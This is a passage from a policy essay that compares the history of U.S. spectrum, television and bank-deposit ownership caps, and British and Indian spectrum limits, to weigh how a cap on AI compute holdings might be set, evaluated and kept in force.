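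A rule is also easier to undo than a statute. The AI Diffusion rule lasted four months before a new administration announced its withdrawal. A new majority on a commission can repeal a cap without Congress, though it has to take comments and give reasons, which can take a year or more. In the meantime it can grant waivers, which staff can sign. A statute that lets an agency set the cap could limit waivers by requiring the commissioners themselves to approve each one and publish their reasons, and by letting opponents go straight to court.

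### A compute cap by treaty

If a treaty set the cap, a country would usually need the consent of the other members to change it. A company that wanted a higher cap would have to persuade several governments. But if each government had a veto, the cap could stay the same for years while the technology changed.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers without amending the treaty. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every member, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A compute treaty could likewise let members adjust its limit by vote but require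 an amendment to change what it covers. Miotti and Wasil's proposal for annual meetings to review a training threshold would fit that model.

Most treaties also let countries withdraw after a period of notice. American presidents have withdrawn from several without a Senate vote, though approving a treaty takes two thirds of the senators present. While the United States remained a member, it would normally need a domestic law to enforce the limit against its companies. If that law merely told an agency to adopt the treaty's figure in its rules, the agency might later claim the power to change that figure, as the FCC did with the 39% cap.

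## From a fixed limit to case-by-case review

The FCC stopped using a fixed limit for mobile spectrum in January 2003, 24 years before its repeal of the television limit is due to take effect. Since then it has reviewed large spectrum deals one at a time, so its decisions show what case-by-case review tends to allow.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a limit such as 45 MHz a rule, and a test such as "the public interest" a standard. Similarly, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving too fast is a standard. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In his account they differ in timing, because lawmakers settle what a rule allows before anyone acts, while officials or judges settle what a standard allows when they decide a case.

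A rule usually costs more to write, because someone has to study the whole industry in advance, but it costs less to apply. Let $F_r$ and $F_s$ be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and $c_r$ and $c_s$ the costs of applying them to one case. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of cases $n$ is large enough:

$$n > \frac{F_r - F_s}{c_s - c_r}$$

Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply in each case, and a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 to apply in each case. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than 100 cases. Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that is common and fairly uniform, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

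Spectrum deals were common. In the year to August 2001, FCC staff handled transfers involving about 1,305 licences covered by the cap, the great majority within ninety days. Only a few deals in a decade would take a bank past 10% of national deposits, so sparing regulators case-by-case reviews is a poor argument for the deposit cap.

Rules and standards also go wrong in different ways. Suppose a carrier with 40 MHz wants another 10 MHz in a city with seven networks. A 45 MHz cap forbids the purchase, though customers would still have seven networks to choose from. Suppose instead that two of the three carriers in a small town hold 20 MHz each. The same cap lets them merge, leaving the town with two carriers. Officials applying a standard can get both cases right if they have good information and judge it well. Kaplow pointed out that adding detail can make a rule more precise, but the rule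 then takes more work to write and follow.

When a limit is fixed, companies lobby over its level, its exceptions and its repeal, usually in one proceeding that their rivals can follow. Under case-by-case review, every deal gives the buyer a new chance to lobby, and the buyer has most of the relevant facts. A fixed limit with generous waivers gives buyers much the same chance, as Nexstar's purchase of Tegna showed.

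### The end of the spectrum cap

When the FCC reviewed the spectrum cap in 1999, CTIA, the established cellular companies' trade association, wanted to abolish it, while PCIA, which represented newer carriers, wanted to keep it. PCIA persuaded two commissioners with figures showing that cellular companies still held more than 80% of the market, according to Gregson's *FCC Keeps Spectrum Cap for Urban Markets*. One of them, Michael Powell, said his vote "took a hard sell".

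The FCC kept the limit at 45 MHz in cities and raised it to 55 MHz in rural areas. A rural cellular company with 25 MHz could now add one of the large 30 MHz licences. The FCC reasoned that thinly populated areas were unlikely to attract many competitors, so letting existing carriers combine would do customers little harm. It also invited carriers to ask for waivers if the cap kept them from offering third-generation (3G) services.

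By 2001 Powell was chairman of the FCC. The law required the agency to review its telecommunications rules every two years and repeal any that competition had made unnecessary, much as it did for broadcasting rules. In a letter of 24 October, the Bush administration asked for complete and immediate repeal of the cap (Gregson, *Bush administration calls for spectrum cap repeal*). On 8 November the FCC voted three to one to raise the urban limit to 55 MHz and end the cap on 1 January 2003.

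The agency had good evidence that competition had grown. In 1994 most customers had only two cellular companies to choose from. By the end of 2000, three quarters of Americans lived in a county where at least five companies offered service. Mobile prices had fallen 12.3% in a year when overall consumer prices rose 3.4%.

Evidence that the cap was doing harm was weaker. The FCC found only four cases of a carrier at the limit in the fifty largest metropolitan areas, and seven in a sample of eighty rural areas. It concluded that most carriers had enough spectrum and that an efficient network needed less than 45 MHz. Yet three large carriers, Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream, were at or near the limit in several markets, according to *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001). These accounts could both be true, because spectrum usually changed hands in blocks of at least 10 MHz,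 so in practice a carrier with 40 MHz already could not add more.

Verizon Wireless objected to any permanent limit more than to the current one. Its spokesman told Wagner (2001) in *FCC Puts an End To Wireless Caps* that even a 55 MHz cap would eventually stop the company from growing. Michael Copps, the commissioner who voted against repeal, called the decision "ready, fire, aim" and said the FCC had not properly studied the risk of monopoly.

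The FCC's own order partly supported Copps. It said the shortage of spectrum was still a significant barrier to new companies in cities, and that the market had many of the features that let companies keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The agency thought it could address those dangers by reviewing each deal. But it treated the competition of 2001 as a reason to end the cap without establishing how much of that competition the cap had produced. Newcomers could buy spectrum in the 1990s partly because the cap limited what the cellular companies could buy.

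The temporary increase to 55 MHz carried little risk by the FCC's reckoning. At least four companies would still be needed to hold the 180 MHz that the cap covered, three with 55 MHz and one with 15 MHz. The agency put the highest possible concentration index at 2,850, up from 2,500. (The squares actually add up to about 2,870.)

The FCC delayed full repeal until 2003 to consider guidelines for judging deals. It warned that without them its decisions might be slow and inconsistent. But Fitzgerald and Wadlow wrote in *The Year in Wireless* that the guidelines had not appeared by September 2002 and seemed unlikely to. CTIA had urged the agency to rely on the Justice Department's general guidelines rather than adopt special rules for wireless mergers. The cap expired before the FCC had told companies what would replace it.

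### The screen

The FCC first used the cap's replacement, a spectrum screen, in the first very large merger after repeal. Cingular agreed in February 2004 to buy AT&T Wireless, one of the combinations analysts had predicted when the FCC voted to end the cap. The FCC used the screen to decide which of several hundred local markets needed a close look. It picked out those where the merged company would hold at least 70 MHz, a little over a third of the roughly 200 MHz then suitable for mobile service. It also used a separate test to find markets where the merger would sharply raise the concentration index. The FCC approved the merger that October, on condition that Cingular sold customers or spectrum in some of those markets.

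As the FCC judged more bands suitable for mobile phones, it raised the screen and kept it at about a third of the total:

| Year | Spectrum counted | Limit or trigger | 45 MHz as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1996** | 180 MHz | 45 MHz (cap) | 25% |
| **2004** | About 200 MHz | 70 MHz (screen) | About 22% |
| **2007** | About 280 MHz | 95 MHz (screen) | 16% |
| **2014** | About 580 MHz | 194 MHz (screen) | 8% |
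| **2026** | 1,123 MHz | 385 MHz (screen) | 4% |

At the screen's current level, three companies (one fewer than under the cap) could hold about 374 MHz each, dividing all the spectrum equally, without reaching the trigger.

Below the trigger, a buyer can usually expect approval, so the screen works almost like a rule. Above it, the FCC decides case by case whether to allow the deal. A company planning a deal therefore gets much of the certainty that a cap would provide, but a rival that fears the deal gets only a closer review.

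The FCC does not appear to publish how many deals above the screen it has approved, scaled back or refused. In the best-known cases, it mostly approved the deal with conditions. Verizon had to give up operations in 105 local markets when it bought Alltel in 2008. In 2019 the FCC voted three to two to let T-Mobile buy Sprint in return for promises that included building a 5G network.

AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile in 2011 is the clearest example of a deal that failed under case-by-case review. FCC staff published a report against the merger, and AT&T gave up the following month. But the Justice Department had already sued to block it under antitrust law, so the FCC's spectrum screen explains little of the outcome.

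In 2014 the FCC tightened its review by looking separately at low frequencies. Its chairman by then was Tom Wheeler, who had campaigned against the cap as head of CTIA. A standard can become stricter under new officials, even ones from the industry, without anyone having to choose a new cap.

### The sales of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 EchoStar, the parent of Dish, agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX. AT&T would pay $23 billion for about 50 MHz nationwide, according to Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026).

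The FCC's Wireless Telecommunications Bureau, a staff division, approved AT&T's purchase on 12 May 2026 and explained its reasoning in *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026). AT&T would hold more than a third of all mobile spectrum in only ten local markets, with under 1% of the population. But it would hold about a third or more of the low-frequency spectrum in 354 markets, where about 65% of Americans live, and its share there would average 37%.

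Staff then looked at AT&T's two national rivals, T-Mobile and Verizon. Both had substantial low-frequency spectrum in all 354 markets, substantial 4G coverage in 349 and significant market shares in 317. The bureau also approved the purchase in the other 37 markets, a few of which had no reliable figures, and wrote that its screens "are not a hard cap".

A fixed limit of one third would have stopped AT&T from buying all the low-frequency spectrum it wanted in places with two thirds of the country's population. That would not necessarily have been better for customers. EchoStar was short of money, and its 3.45 GHz spectrum was unused when the companies applied. Two critics of the sale, Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute, accepted that AT&T was a better buyer than T-Mobile or Verizon because the spectrum would help it catch up with them.

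The decision also shows how much a standard relies on a deal's opponents to make the case against it. The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, complained that the three national companies were accumulating too much spectrum. The FCC called such concerns "generalized" and said that it looks at the specific markets in each deal. Nobody had made a detailed case about low-frequency spectrum in the 354 markets. The FCC's answer is fair in one proceeding, but if it gives the same answer in every proceeding, it never has to decide whether the three companies together hold too much.

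In case-by-case review, regulators can also lose sight of what they expected from earlier deals. When T-Mobile bought Sprint, federal officials expected Dish to replace Sprint as a fourth national network. In 2026 FCC staff found that EchoStar, Dish's parent, had only about 1.2% of mobile connections and had not played a significant role, and they concluded that its retreat would do little harm. The failure of one merger's remedy thus became a reason to approve the next deal. According to Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026), FCC chairman Brendan Carr had "essentially forced" EchoStar to sell by threatening to revoke its licences, which would mean that the agency helped cause the retreat its staff then judged harmless.

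One fixed cap did apply when AT&T filed its application in September 2025. For four years after the auction of the 3.45 GHz band, no company could hold more than 40 MHz of it in any area. AT&T asked for a waiver, but the limit expired on 4 January 2026, while staff were still reviewing the sale. Staff then dismissed the request as unnecessary. AT&T could then hold up to 100 MHz of the band, which in some areas was all of it. The expiry date mainly meant that AT&T had to wait, though such dates can also protect the public from outdated rules.

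The bureau took nearly eight months to decide. Most transfers under the cap had taken less than three months, though few were as large or involved as many other requests.

On the same day, FCC staff approved EchoStar's sale to SpaceX, which plans to connect ordinary phones directly to satellites. SpaceX would hold at most 75 MHz in any market, far below the screen's 385 MHz trigger, and the FCC took this as a sign that the sale raised no competitive concern. But the screen measures a company's share of the spectrum for ordinary mobile service, so it could miss a company that dominated a new service with much less spectrum. Gomez warned that one or two companies could control satellite-to-phone service. On 29 October the FCC agreed to ask for comments on a screen for satellite spectrum (Neenan 2026, *FCC Clears Slate of Spectrum Items, Including Proposal to Expand Direct-to-Device*).

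In *Applications of T-Mobile USA, Inc. and Grain Management, LLC* (2026), FCC staff let T-Mobile exchange some 800 MHz licences for cash and 600 MHz licences, although its holdings already exceeded the screen that triggers review. T-Mobile would still have up to 426 MHz in some markets. Staff found that the exchange did not trigger the screen again, because it slightly reduced holdings the FCC had already approved. Once the FCC has allowed a company to exceed the screen, that higher level becomes the starting point for the next decision.

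### Limits in Britain and India

Britain and India went on using fixed numbers, though both changed them as their markets changed.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sets spectrum caps for individual auctions. In the 2018 auction, it barred any company from ending up with more than 340 MHz, about 37% of the spectrum it expected to be usable by 2020. Three, the smallest of the four networks, sued for a cap of about 30% and lost. For the 2021 auction, Ofcom raised the limit to 416 MHz, again about 37%. Bidders could plan around a fixed limit, which Ofcom recalculated when new spectrum became available.

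Ofcom's caps apply only to spectrum that companies win at auction, while regulators review mergers case by case. Vodafone and Three merged in 2025 after a separate competition review, and agreed to sell some of their spectrum to Virgin Media O2, a rival network. The deposit cap is somewhat similar, since it restricts purchases but not internal growth.

India limits the percentage of spectrum an operator can hold, and the limits apply to mergers as well as auctions. Until 2018 an operator could hold no more than 25% of the spectrum assigned in a service area and no more than half of any one band. The government raised the overall limit to 35% and replaced the single-band limits with a 50% limit on combined holdings below 1 GHz. At the time, Vodafone's Indian business and Idea were about to merge, and the old limits would have forced them to give up spectrum in some areas. For its 2022 auction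 of 5G spectrum, India set limits of 40% on several groups of bands.

India's spectrum limits were percentages, so the amount an operator could hold grew automatically with the total supply. The percentages still rose as the industry consolidated. A percentage cap therefore removes the need to raise the limit as the total grows, but it doesn't remove pressure from other sources, such as consolidation.

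### What a growing total does to a cap

Growth in mobile spectrum made the FCC's 45 MHz cap out of date, but it did not require the FCC to give up a limit. Under that cap, a company could now hold only 4% of the spectrum, and it would take 25 companies to hold it all. No regulator would have kept the cap at that level, but the FCC could have kept it at the original proportion, a quarter of the total. That would now be 281 MHz, well below the 405 MHz that AT&T may now hold in some markets and the 426 MHz that T-Mobile may hold.

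The total will probably keep growing. The FCC plans to auction another 160 MHz by July 2027, according to TV Tech's *FCC Adopts Plan for C-Band Auction in July 2027* (2026). If the FCC adds all 160 MHz to the screen, the total will be 1,283 MHz and a third will be about 428 MHz. T-Mobile could then drop below one third in every market without selling anything, if it bought none of the new spectrum. The FCC must auction 800 MHz in all by September 2034, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Vote on Upper C-band Auction Rules in July* (2026). If all 800 MHz were added to the screen, 45 MHz would be 2.3% of the total.

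Compute has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Let $S_0$ be the stock today and $g$ its yearly growth factor. A quantity cap of $Q$ then allows one owner a share of

$$s(t) = \frac{Q}{S_0\, g^t}$$

after $t$ years. A share cap of $s$ allows one owner a quantity of $s\,S_0\,g^t$.

The table starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. It compares a quantity cap of 5 million, which was then a quarter of the total and about what Google owned, with a share cap of 25%:

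| End of year | World stock | Share allowed by the 5 million cap | Fewest owners under the 5 million cap | Quantity allowed by the 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | 20 million | 25% | 4 | 5 million |
| **2026** | 66 million | 7.6% | 14 | 16.5 million |
| **2027** | 218 million | 2.3% | 44 | 54 million |
| **2028** | 719 million | 0.7% | 144 | 180 million |

The spectrum cap would have taken thirty years to fall from 25% of the total to 4%. If the stock of compute keeps growing at this rate, a compute cap would fall that far in about 18 months. Growth may well slow, because chip factories and power supplies take years to build. But even if the stock only doubled each year, it would take less than three years.

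The quantity cap would also change the industry almost immediately. Google could buy none of the 46 million H100-equivalents added in 2026. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle could together buy about 11 million before reaching the limit. Other companies would have to find the money, sites and electricity for the remaining 35 million, or much of that capacity would never be built. Supporters who want to slow AI development might welcome the shortfall, but those who only want more owners would probably have to accept a higher cap within the year.

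A share cap avoids this squeeze but doesn't limit absolute size. At the end of 2028 it would allow one company 180 million H100-equivalents, nine times the world stock three years earlier. That is acceptable if the aim is to stop one company from outweighing the others, but the cap is useless if the danger comes from what any company could do with that much compute.

Legislators could try to combine the two by writing a quantity cap that rises by a set percentage every year, but small forecast errors would compound quickly. If the 5 million cap rose 3.3-fold a year while the stock only doubled, after three years the cap would be 112% of the world's compute and would limit nobody. If the cap doubled each year and the stock grew 3.3-fold, the cap would fall to 5.6% of the world's compute over the same period. Ofcom's approach of recalculating the number from a fixed percentage is safer, but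 Ofcom could do this at auctions every few years, whereas companies buy chips all the time.

By Kaplow's reasoning, frequent purchases also favour a rule over a standard. Officials could not hold an eight-month inquiry into every large order of chips. They could more easily publish the total stock and let each company work out how much it may buy, but the total would have to be recent. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, a 25% cap based on last year's total would be only 7.6% of the current stock. Averaging the last two years' totals, much as the Federal Reserve does for its limit on liabilities, would lower the cap to about 4.9%.

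## What happened where caps held and where they were lifted

Clear Channel, a Texas broadcaster, owned 60 radio stations in 1996 and over 1,200 by 2003, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-903*. Congress made that growth possible with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which required the FCC to remove its national limit on radio ownership. The limit had been 20 AM and 20 FM stations for most owners.

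Clear Channel could not have grown so large under the old limit. It is much harder to establish whether listeners, advertisers and radio workers were better off under that limit.

### Radio after 1996

Companies bought and sold 2,100 radio stations in 1996, according to Macmillan's *Radio Ownership*. Clear Channel had 453 by October 1998 (Center for Public Integrity's *FCC dawdled as radio grew*). It later owned around 1,200, just under 10% of the country's stations, and together with nine other companies it reached two thirds of the radio audience, according to *Radio Deregulation and Consolidation*. The number of station owners fell from 6,600 in 1995 to about 4,400 in 2005.

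The same act relaxed the limits on how many stations one company could own in a single market, as the FCC's *Review of the Radio Industry, 2001* (2001) explains. The new maximum in the largest markets was eight. The average number of owners in each market fell from 13.5 in 1996 to 9.9 in 2002, according to the Center for Effective Government's summary of FCC research. The relaxed local limits probably explain most of that fall, because a national limit would not have stopped a small company from buying a rival in the same market.

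Most studies of programming are about these local mergers. Berry and Waldfogel, in *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting*, compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997, a period when the average concentration index in major markets rose by almost 65%. They found that concentration reduced the number of new stations but increased the variety of formats, such as country or news. They think owners placed their stations in neighbouring formats to leave no gap for a newcomer. Their later version, *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety* (2001), makes the more cautious claim that formats increased relative to the number of stations, with only "some evidence" of an absolute increase.

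Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, found no overall gain in variety among music stations. Companies that bought a competing station tended to make the two stations less alike, so that they took fewer listeners from each other. But the changes also made them more like other companies' stations, and the listeners they gained came from those rivals.

Counting formats may also overstate variety. The Future of Music Coalition, a musicians' advocacy group, found that the average market had more formats in 2000 than in 1996, but many songs were on the playlists of several formats (ScienceBlog's *Commercial Radio Station Ownership Consolidation Shown to Harm Artists and the Public*).

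In 2002, two FCC economists, Keith Brown and George Williams, studied advertising prices, which had risen by about 68% after inflation between 1996 and 2001. They attributed most of the rise to economic growth and only three or four percentage points to local concentration. They also found that national and regional advertisers paid somewhat less where large national companies owned more of the stations. This finding is some of the only evidence on the national limit itself, and it suggests that advertisers lost little when the limit was lifted.

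Przemysław Jeziorski's *Effects of Mergers in Two-sided Markets* weighs the benefits of variety against the harm from market power. He modelled the choices of listeners and advertisers, then calculated what would have happened without the mergers. In the version published in 2014, the mergers made listeners about 0.9% better off and cost advertisers about $300 million a year. Most of this evidence concerns companies that owned several stations in one city.

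There is less evidence on employment. A large owner could use one presenter's recordings on stations in many cities. In a 2006 study for the Future of Music Coalition, Peter DiCola linked consolidation to lower employment and pay. But cheaper digital equipment would have let smaller companies cut staff too.

Clear Channel later shrank to 840 stations, according to Macmillan's list, though no cap required it to. It took on heavy debt in a 2008 buyout and filed for bankruptcy in 2018 under its new name, iHeartMedia. Newsmax, a cable news channel that opposed repeal of the television cap, cited radio companies' debts as a warning. In its July 2026 draft, the FCC rejected such warnings as "vague and speculative".

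### Local news under large owners

The evidence on television is better because researchers have transcripts of the news. Opponents of repeal gave the FCC a study in which the political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain examined Sinclair's September 2017 purchase of 14 stations from the Bonten group. Ten of the stations, in seven markets, had their own news programmes.

Martin and McCrain collected weekday newscasts from 743 stations between June and December 2017 and split them into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each segment concerned local politics, national politics and other topics. They then compared the change at the stations Sinclair had bought with the change at other stations in the same markets. If national coverage rose by five percentage points at the purchased stations and by two at their rivals,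 they would attribute three points to the purchase. This comparison removes the effect of events, such as an election, that affect every station in a market equally.

After the purchase, the share of the purchased stations' news spent on national politics rose by about three percentage points relative to their rivals, an increase of about a quarter over the average level. The share spent on local politics fell by about 1.5 points. In a half-hour programme, that is about 54 more seconds of national politics and 27 fewer of local politics.

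The researchers also measured political slant by comparing the stations' phrases with those that Republicans and Democrats used in Congress. The purchased stations moved right by about one standard deviation, which is large compared with the usual differences between stations.

Viewers do not seem to have wanted these changes. The purchased stations lost about 600 households per programme relative to their rivals. That fall is small enough to be due to chance, but the figures rule out a gain of more than about 700. Cost may have mattered as much as politics, since a national story is cheap when every station can use it. Sinclair's stations also gave more time to scandals involving President Trump, which did not help the company's political side.

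This was one owner, ten newsrooms and only four months after the purchase. Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024), in *Media Consolidation*, examined 216 purchases by the three largest station groups, using transcripts from 2013 to 2019. The average newscast mentioned local places about 15 times and a local mayor 0.12 times, or once in about eight newscasts. The table shows how these figures changed relative to other stations in the same market:

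| Buyer | Stations bought | Mentions of local places per newscast | Mentions of mayors per newscast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sinclair** | 63 | −1.6 | −0.040 |
| **Nexstar** | 78 | +1.2 | +0.042 |
| **Gray** | 75 | No clear change | No clear change |

Sinclair lengthened the advertising breaks in local news by about 6%, and Nexstar by about 4%. Neither cutting nor adding local coverage had much effect on audiences. The researchers also found no clear change in how much people knew about their members of Congress, perhaps because each station purchase usually affected only one of several newsrooms in a city.

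In the July draft, the FCC concluded from this study that the effect of consolidation varies by merger, which supports judging each deal separately. The results show that a large owner does not necessarily cut local news. But Martin and colleagues warn against treating them as support for a more hands-off approach. Although the FCC expects competition for viewers to protect local news, the researchers found that viewers barely responded when coverage changed.

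They also stress the value of rules that preserve competition within each market. When they did the study, one company generally could not own two of a market's four most popular stations. A federal appeals court struck down that restriction in 2025, and the FCC is now reconsidering its other local limits. Future mergers could therefore do more harm than the ones they studied.

Case-by-case review also requires officials to predict how a buyer will run its newsrooms. If officials approved Nexstar and refused Sinclair because of the companies' records on news, they would be judging editorial choices, which the First Amendment makes difficult. A size limit avoids that problem but blocks buyers that would improve coverage.

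To show that scale can help local news, the FCC cited figures from the National Association of Broadcasters for November 2011 and November 2023:

| | 2011 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Station groups** | 140 | 62 | −56% |
| **Stations counted** | 939 | 1,139 | +21% |
| **Hours of local news** | 76,328 | 114,089 | +49% |
| **Hours per station** | 81 | 100 | +23% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. The FCC cited the increase in total hours, but more than half of that increase disappears after adjusting for the larger number of stations. The rest occurred while the cap was in force, so the cap did not prevent it. Growth might have been greater without the cap, but the figures include no comparison that could show this.

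The agency also relied on examples from the companies. Scripps, another station group, bought stations in Salt Lake City and Las Vegas that had no local news, and says they now broadcast 25 and 21.5 hours of it a week. Nexstar says its stations added over 28,000 hours of local news between 2019 and 2024. The added hours are a benefit if the news is original, but the companies naturally chose their best cases.

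Free Press (2025), which opposed repeal, says that fewer stations produce original local news than in 1996, and that large chains replace it with duplicated programmes. Both sides could be right, because one newsroom can fill many hours on several stations.

Carr argues that television could decline as local newspapers have. He says nearly 3,500 papers have closed, and he partly blames an FCC rule that restricted investment in them. That rule kept broadcasters from owning a daily paper in the same area, but it did not limit how many papers a chain could own nationally. Gannett grew to control about a sixth of all local dailies, according to Martin and colleagues. The newspaper industry is therefore poor evidence that national scale saves local journalism.

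Technology explains much of the pressure on stations. According to figures in the FCC's draft, broadcast had 18.5% of television viewing in June 2025, compared with 46% for streaming. Stations' advertising revenue fell by 42.9% after inflation between 2000 and 2024. Larger groups might bargain better with networks and advertisers, but they would face the same competition from streaming. Gomez also doubts that local stations would benefit, because the large groups "increasingly dictate" what those stations broadcast.

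### The five largest banks

The five largest American banks held 12% of the country's deposits in 1994 and nearly 40% fifteen years later, according to ILSR. Their share is still a little under 40%, so almost all the growth in concentration since the deposit cap began came in the cap's first fifteen years.

The cap did little to prevent this because it applies to one bank at a time. If no firm may hold more than a fraction $s$ of a market, the largest $k$ firms can together hold up to

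$$k \times s$$

A 10% cap allows five banks to hold half of all deposits, even if none of them uses an exception or grows past the cap on its own. To keep the five largest at their 1994 total of 12%, Congress would have needed a cap of 2.4%, which BankAmerica already exceeded.

The law that created the cap also opened most of the country to interstate mergers, so the rise in concentration doesn't show that the cap had no effect. The largest banks could have bought even more without it. But the cap probably blocked few purchases until Bank of America came close to 10% in 2004, and for the next few years it mainly restricted that one bank. For most of this period, the five largest banks would probably have grown about as much without the cap.

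The cap may have had more effect since the 2008 crisis. Bank of America and JPMorgan could no longer buy healthy banks in other states, and the top five banks' share stopped rising. From 2018 to 2025, the separate limit on Wells Fargo's assets also held that share down. The cap's own contribution is uncertain because no one can observe which mergers the banks would have proposed without it.

Research on deposit rates mostly concerns local competition. Robin Prager and Timothy Hannan found that large mergers within American local markets in the early 1990s lowered deposit rates. Dario Focarelli and Fabio Panetta found the same short-term effect in Italy, but rates there rose in the long run as the merged banks became more efficient. Neither result shows what a national cap does, because a merger between banks in different states may leave every local market unchanged.

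Large banks often pay depositors less. When the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was above 5% in 2023, JPMorgan and Bank of America paid 0.01% on standard savings accounts, while some online banks paid over 4%. Customers may accept low rates in return for more branches or better apps, so low rates alone don't prove that the largest banks have too much market power.

The strongest argument for limiting bank size may be that large banks have implicit government support. If investors expect the government to rescue a large bank, they will lend to it at lower rates. In 2014 the GAO compared the borrowing costs of large and small bank companies using 42 statistical models. All 42 showed that large banks had lower borrowing costs in 2008 and 2009. For 2011 to 2013, more than half showed that large banks paid more than small ones. Most of the models predicted that large banks would regain their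 advantage if credit risk returned to its crisis level.

Higher capital requirements and new plans for closing failed banks may explain part of the change after 2009. A 10% deposit cap probably explains very little of it, because it allowed banks to grow far larger than those the government had already rescued.

### Mobile phones after the spectrum cap

In the July draft, the FCC cites mobile phones as a precedent for ending the television cap and calls case-by-case review "nimble", but makes no claim about what happened to prices or competition.

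Six national carriers competed when the spectrum cap ended in January 2003. Cingular's purchase of AT&T Wireless in 2004 left five, and Sprint's merger with Nextel in 2005 left four. T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint in 2020 left three. The FCC's index of market concentration, calculated from subscriber numbers in each region, rose from about 2,150 in 2003 to about 3,100 in 2017.

The old cap allowed companies to merge if they sold spectrum where they held too much. A cap of 45 or 55 MHz would have become unworkable as the supply of spectrum grew. But if the FCC had kept the limit at a quarter of the total, T-Mobile and Sprint would have had to sell a lot of spectrum in much of the country. Access to Sprint's spectrum was a main reason for the merger, so they might not have gone ahead.

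Prices fell both with and without the cap. The government's price index for mobile service fell by about a third in the five years to the end of 2002 and by roughly another 30% by 2019, while consumer prices in general rose by almost 40%. The slower decline after 2003 fits the view that the cap had protected competition. However, several new carriers entered the market in the earlier period, and a one-off fall in prices was likely as they won customers from the old cellular companies. A price index is also hard to adjust for changes such as the smartphones and much faster networks that arrived in the later period.

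Studies that compare countries offer a better test of mergers. Christos Genakos, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven examined 33 countries from 2002 to 2014. They estimated that, compared with no merger, a typical merger from four carriers to three raised prices by about 16% and investment per carrier by about 19%. The industry's total investment did not clearly change.

Individual mergers have affected prices differently. Researchers for the European Commission found that prices rose after T-Mobile bought Orange's Dutch business in 2007, but found no such rise after it bought tele.ring, an Austrian rival, in 2006. When Austria went from four carriers to three in 2013, its regulators reported large price increases. Prices later fell as new companies began to sell service over the existing networks.

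The effect of the T-Mobile and Sprint merger is still in dispute. The states that sued to stop it in 2019 predicted that it would cost the two companies' subscribers at least $4.5 billion a year. The price index for mobile service stayed roughly level in the first years after the merger while other prices rose quickly, so service became cheaper after inflation. T-Mobile also used Sprint's spectrum to build a very fast 5G network. The merger's supporters cite both facts as evidence that customers gained.

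But prices had been falling before the merger even without adjusting for inflation, and they might have kept falling with four carriers. Customers of AT&T and Verizon argued this when they sued T-Mobile's parent company in 2022, claiming that weaker competition had raised their bills. T-Mobile had promised regulators not to raise prices for three years, so prices in those years may understate the merger's long-term effect. In 2024 it raised prices on some older plans.

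National carriers charge much the same prices everywhere, so researchers cannot evaluate the Sprint merger by comparing cities where Sprint was strong with cities where it was weak, the way they compared stations in the Sinclair study. They have to compare the United States with other countries or model the American market, and the answer depends heavily on which they choose.

### Measuring the effects of a compute cap

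The arithmetic of the deposit cap also applies to compute. The five largest American owners held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Capping each owner's total holdings at 10% would limit any five owners to a combined 50%. A 25% cap would not limit the combined share of five owners, because four companies could own all the compute.

A national compute cap would also be hard to evaluate, for the same reason as the T-Mobile merger. It would apply to every large owner at once, and cloud companies sell the same capacity to customers across the country. If chip rental prices rose, researchers could not easily tell whether the cap had held back construction or demand had grown.

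Officials could make the cap's effects easier to measure by collecting figures before it begins, such as the hourly price of renting common chips, how long customers wait for a large cluster, and how much capacity goes to developers that the largest owners have not invested in. Congress could also avoid changing other rules for cloud companies at the same time. In 1996 it changed the national and local radio limits together, and researchers have struggled to separate their effects since.

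## Whether the record predicts how long a compute cap would last

The deposit cap has stood at 10% since 1994, yet two banks now hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. Whether a cap has lasted depends on the test. Its number can stay in the law, or it can go on constraining the largest firms, and a cap may pass one test and fail the other:

| | Bank deposits | Television | Mobile spectrum |
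|---|---|---|---|
| **Years in force** | 32 so far | 85 so far | About 8 |
| **First loosening** | None; Congress extended the cap in 2010 | 1944, from three stations to five | 1999, from 45 MHz to 55 MHz in rural areas |
| **Were the largest firms at the limit then?** | Does not apply; Bank of America passed 10% in 2007 | Probably not, since few stations existed | In some markets |
| **Replacement** | None | Case-by-case review from January 2027, unless a court intervenes | Case-by-case review, later with a screen |
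| **Did the number last?** | Yes | No; it rose five times before the repeal | No |
| **Did it keep constraining the largest firms?** | Only their purchases | Less and less, because of the UHF discount and then Nexstar's waiver | In some markets, until it ended |

The two kinds of durability may conflict. The deposit cap lets a large bank grow without acquisitions, so the bank has less reason to push for repeal than Verizon Wireless had under the spectrum cap. A compute cap that covered only takeovers might last for decades because it would barely restrict Google.

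### The argument for pessimism

The history of these caps suggests an argument that a stricter compute cap would not last:

1. Governments loosen caps once large firms reach them.
2. Those firms gain a great deal from a looser cap, while the public's losses are spread so thinly that few people resist.
3. AI companies would reach a cap quickly and can afford to lobby heavily.
4. A compute cap would therefore lose its force within a few years.

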